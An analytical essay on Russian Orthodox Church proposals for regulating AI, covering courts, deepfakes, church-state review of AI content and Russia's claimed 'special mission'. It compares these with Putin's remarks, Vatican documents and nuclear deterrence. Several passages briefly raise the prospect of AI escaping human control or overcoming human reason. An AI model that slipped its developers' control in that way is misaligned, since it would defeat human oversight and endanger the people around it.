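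Kirill was more precise about the courts. He knew of proposals to digitise court decisions and asked for a law limiting AI's part in preparing them, so that a human court, not "soulless algorithms", would judge people. He argued that a judge can take account of many circumstances and follow a moral imperative. This would be the easiest of his requests to turn into law, because he named a specific use of AI and who must make the decision. But a judge who signed every draft a program produced would still comply, so the law would have to state what work the judge must do in person.

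Kirill also asked the deputies to consider regulating deepfakes, which he said hinder criminal investigations, threaten national security and damage reputations. He did not say whether the law should punish the person who makes a deepfake, the person who spreads it or the platform that carries it.

Kirill did not propose a regulator, licences or penalties. A churchman can reasonably leave such details to legislators, but without them "strict control" could mean safety tests before a company releases a model, or a list of subjects the model must avoid. Safety tests would better address his fear that AI could escape human control, but he did not ask for them.

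### Proposals from other churchmen

The most concrete proposals came from Fyodor Lukyanov, a priest who chairs the patriarchal commission on the family. At a Moscow round table in April 2023, he called for a legal ban on giving programs human features and for a compulsory notice telling people when they are talking to AI. OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI* (2025) also credits him with proposals to label AI-made content and to keep minors from using AI too early. The notice rule, at least, would be fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot displays the notice. Dushakova and Dushakova point out that news reports presented the ban as a demand from the Church, although it was one priest's suggestion in a talk at an academic event.

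In March 2024, Metropolitan Clement of Kaluga and Borovsk proposed a more modest plan in which the Church would study believers' concerns about AI and bring them to the state, Orthodoxia News Agency reported. He was leading the commission the Holy Synod had chosen for this work, and he admitted that the Church cannot ban AI but can "raise its voice". He named no systems or penalties because he first wanted to find out what worried people. Believers may not notice every danger, however, and Kirill had warned in 2019 that people can lose their freedom to technology without feeling it.

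In June 2025, Bishop Siluan reported to the Supreme Church Council on "challenges connected with the development of artificial intelligence". The press service published the report's title and the full text of Kirill's introduction, which Orthodoxia News Agency carried. Kirill said that the changes AI brings must not undermine the basic values of human life, listing faith, love, freedom, responsibility and family values. He asked theologians to work out a response but did not ask for a law.

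Kirill's main worry at the council was that AI would replace conversation between people. He conceded that talking to a machine can be quicker than talking to a person, and sometimes richer in content, and noted that people use AI as a personal psychologist. But he argued that people who stop talking to one another may lose the ability to love, forgive and sympathise. Humanity would then be unable to tell good from evil and could accept a villain as a great leader, which is how the Antichrist could come. In January he had left open what part AI might play in this. The process he described in June requires neither a central store of data nor a machine beyond human control. Psychologists can study its first step by measuring whether people who confide in chatbots see less of their friends. The later steps are much harder to support, because a lonely person can still know right from wrong.

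On 18 October 2026 Bishop Feoktist of Pereslavl and Uglich proposed that the state, and the Church together with the state, should regulate both AI technology and what it produces. The headline of Vesti's *В РПЦ призвали ввести церковно-государственное регулирование ИИ* (2026) attributed the call to the Church, but the bishop was giving his own opinion. His model is the Church's system for reviewing books. Its Publishing Council, which Clement chairs, decides whether church shops should recommend a book, allow it or keep it off the shelves. Feoktist expects the Church to judge AI content similarly, by whether it is fit to distribute and good for the soul.

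A chatbot cannot be reviewed like a finished book because it writes a new text for every user. Reviewers would have to approve the model itself or check samples of its answers. The Publishing Council also controls only what church shops sell, and readers can buy a rejected book elsewhere. To keep AI content off the wider internet, the Church would need the state to enforce its judgement, including against Muslims and unbelievers. Feoktist did not say who would decide if bishops and officials disagreed, or what would happen to someone who published without approval.

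In a second report from the same day, Vesti quoted him on limits built into AI models. He said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, avoids discussing China's policy on Taiwan, and that a model without limits would give out a working recipe for a bomb. He said models that Russians make or use should also have limits, including limits on manipulating human freedom. Unlike a refusal to explain how to make a bomb, which protects the public, a refusal to discuss Taiwan protects a government from criticism and leaves users less free to learn and judge.

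Four days after Feoktist spoke, RIA Novosti reported that the Synod had made the bioethics commission responsible for working out a Church position on AI. The commission, now renamed to include "high technologies", will also deal with state bodies, scientists, businesses and public organisations. The published decision contains no system for approving AI content. The decision also means that the Church had only begun to prepare an official position when Kirill addressed the World Russian People's Council five weeks later. In the OrthoChristian article, the priest Tarasiy Borozenets had already advised believers not to treat AI as a "sign of the end times".

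### How Orthodox communities used AI in 2023

Dushakova and Dushakova studied how followers of the Russian Orthodox Church, and Old Believers, whose ancestors rejected its seventeenth-century reforms, discussed generative AI. They collected 3,043 messages from Russian social and news media in 2023 in which a word for generative AI appeared close to a religious one. Most of the discussion was about dangers and where to set limits. People accepted AI as an everyday tool but objected when it entered matters of religious meaning, for example by replacing a pastor.

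The most common use of AI was making or editing pictures. In February 2023 an online community of the Valaam monastery posted nine AI images of the monastery and received a lively response. Another diocese tried to draw the characters of a visual novel for young people with a neural network, disliked the results and hired artists, who imitated the look of AI pictures. Dushakova and Dushakova found no attempts on religious platforms to generate texts. But by December 2025 Kirill was complaining about priests who prepared sermons with AI.

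Public posts give an incomplete picture, because Old Believers said in interviews that they regularly used ChatGPT but preferred not to mention it online. The study also covers only the first year in which Russians had wide access to such tools, including the first Russian ones.

Clergy took much the same position in October 2026. Alexander Volkov, a priest who speaks for the Moscow diocese, was asked about an AI-made icon in a Catholic chapel in Belarus. According to Vesti, he said he accepted AI products where they help people but opposed them where they might bring something harmful into a sacred space. Vasily Gelevan, a Moscow archpriest, told Vesti that some people in the Church already use AI and that the results must agree with its teaching. A church can enforce such limits on its own premises without a new law, but Feoktist's proposal would also apply to people outside the Church.

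### Russia's special mission

In the November address, Kirill gave Russia a leading role in taming AI. According to Meduza's summary, he said the country has a special mission because Russians are both deeply religious and highly advanced in science and technology. Meduza also reports that he presented Russia as an alternative to a civilisation built on consumption, and described this as a source of hope and a duty to the world. Kommersant quotes him as saying that Russia and its people "bear responsibility before the whole world", and reports his claim that Russia's religious view of world events will keep neural networks from overcoming human reason.

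Kirill's idea that Russia has a mission is older than his interest in AI. In Ivanov's transcript, he says that Russia has for centuries stood in the way of forces that want to rule the world, and names 1812 and 1941, when Napoleon and Hitler invaded. In the Duma address, he said while discussing family life and morals that Russia follows a "special, alternative" path of civilisation.

Kirill's own evidence casts doubt on his claim of deep faith. He told the Duma that, according to priests and sociological studies, many Russians who profess traditional values also approve of abortion and tolerate adultery. His claim about science also needs support. On the day of Kirill's address, President Vladimir Putin called for help for Russian AI models and faster construction of data centres. Kommersant quotes Putin's complaint that foreign partners "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult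 position, which suggests that Russia has depended heavily on foreign technology.

Even if Russia has both religious faith and technical skill, the same people may not have both. Programmers will decide how the country's AI works, and they may not be believers. Kirill would need to show that faith affects what Russian developers build.

### Putin on AI and values

At AI Journey, an international AI conference, Putin said that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of users and shapes "their consciousness and value code", Vesti reported. He added that science had confirmed this fear during the year, though Vesti's report identifies no research. In Meduza's summary, Russia must monitor the safety, quality and behaviour of its own basic models. In Vesti's stronger version, Russia must set the standards for all three, which would mean deciding how the models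 should behave as well as monitoring them.

Kirill told the Duma in January 2025 that Western AI programs instil a particular set of values and that Russian AI "must be sovereign". Putin similarly said that the sovereignty of "our thinking" was at stake, according to Kommersant. In a greeting that his envoy read to the World Russian People's Council, Putin wrote that true sovereignty is impossible without spiritual, moral, patriotic and family values. The Church gives the state a moral reason to build its own AI and gets from the state a chance to influence what that AI teaches.

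Kirill's spokesman, Vladimir Legoida, sees AI differently. OrthoChristian reports that in 2025 he described it as a tool with no values of its own, good or bad depending on how people use it. Kirill and Putin have the better argument here, since developers choose what a model learns from and which answers to reward.

Kirill and Putin differ over whom they want to protect. Kirill called a religious worldview a guarantee of the sovereignty of all humanity. If that is true, a devout Catholic in Brazil or Muslim in Indonesia already has that protection, and it is unclear why they need Russia. Putin wants to preserve Russia's identity and prove the advantage of its values. By his own reasoning, a Russian model would quietly shape the minds of its foreign users. Anyone who objects to shaping minds this way must also object when Russia does it, including to its own citizens who do not share the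 official values.

Kirill also told the council that Russians hold "the same values" as the countries that treat them as outcasts. This makes it harder to explain why AI from those countries should threaten Russia. He would probably repeat what he said in the Duma, that most people in the West share his values but cannot influence their governments. On that view, the danger comes from whoever controls a model, which was also his concern when he spoke of a single centre of power in 2019. A Russian ministry that decided what every Russian model may output would be such a centre for Russia.

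### The Vatican and international agreements

The Vatican also claims to speak for the good of all people, but it gives no nation a special role. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published two days before Kirill's Duma address, divides responsibility for AI among users, families, companies, governments and international organisations, each acting at its own level. It also warns against leaving power over AI to a few large companies. Pope Leo XIV also addressed AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, in May 2026. Catholics therefore have official documents on AI to discuss, while members of the Russian Orthodox Church still have mainly speeches.

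The Vatican can easily speak in universal terms because it has no AI industry or army to protect. But sharing responsibility has a practical advantage over entrusting it to one state, because if one overseer fails, others remain. A drawback is that each may wait for the others to act.

The Russian Orthodox Church does not appear to have joined any international statement on AI, such as the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM, and which Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023. The Synod's list of partners for its commission does not include foreign churches or international bodies. This is hard to reconcile with a warning addressed to all humanity, because Russia cannot restrain a dangerous model in another country without that country's help.

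### Nuclear weapons as a test of "taming"

Kirill told the Duma that people had already "bridled" nuclear energy, so that the atom had peaceful uses as well as being a weapon and a deterrent. He wanted similar "red flags" for AI. His attitude to Russia's nuclear weapons therefore gives some idea of what he would count as bringing AI under control.

In October 2023 Kirill gave one of the Church's highest honours to the nuclear physicist Radiy Ilkayev at the monastery in Sarov. Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that he credited nuclear weapons with keeping Russia "independent and free". He also named Saint Seraphim of Sarov as patron of the country's "nuclear shield", although the nuclear centre's builders had destroyed the monastery's main cathedral and six other churches. The article, a hostile opinion piece, argues that crediting weapons with saving Russia shows a lack of belief in God's omnipotence,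 but a believer can think that God protects a country through ordinary means.

Still, the episode suggests that Kirill can regard a terrible weapon as under control when Russia holds it for a purpose he approves. The same reasoning would allow a powerful Russian AI system with the Church's blessing. Borozenets, by contrast, objects to any weapon that makes life-and-death decisions without a human, because nobody would then be morally responsible. Kirill made no request about military AI in his Duma address.

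The nuclear example also weakens his claim that only faith gives people a chance of controlling AI. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, most of the physicists who built the Soviet bomb were atheists. Kirill says Saint Seraphim guided them, but if a saint can guide atheists, the people who control a dangerous technology do not need to be believers.

Nuclear deterrence depends on governments controlling their weapons, and a bomb does not choose its own target. An AI system that its developers could not control would be as dangerous to Russia as to anyone else, whoever owned it. Treaties and inspectors also restrain nuclear technology, and inspectors can measure uranium and count missiles. A trained model is a file that people can copy, so it would be harder to inspect. If Kirill wants similar red flags for AI, he will have to say who may inspect a Russian model and whether Russia should let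 foreigners do it.
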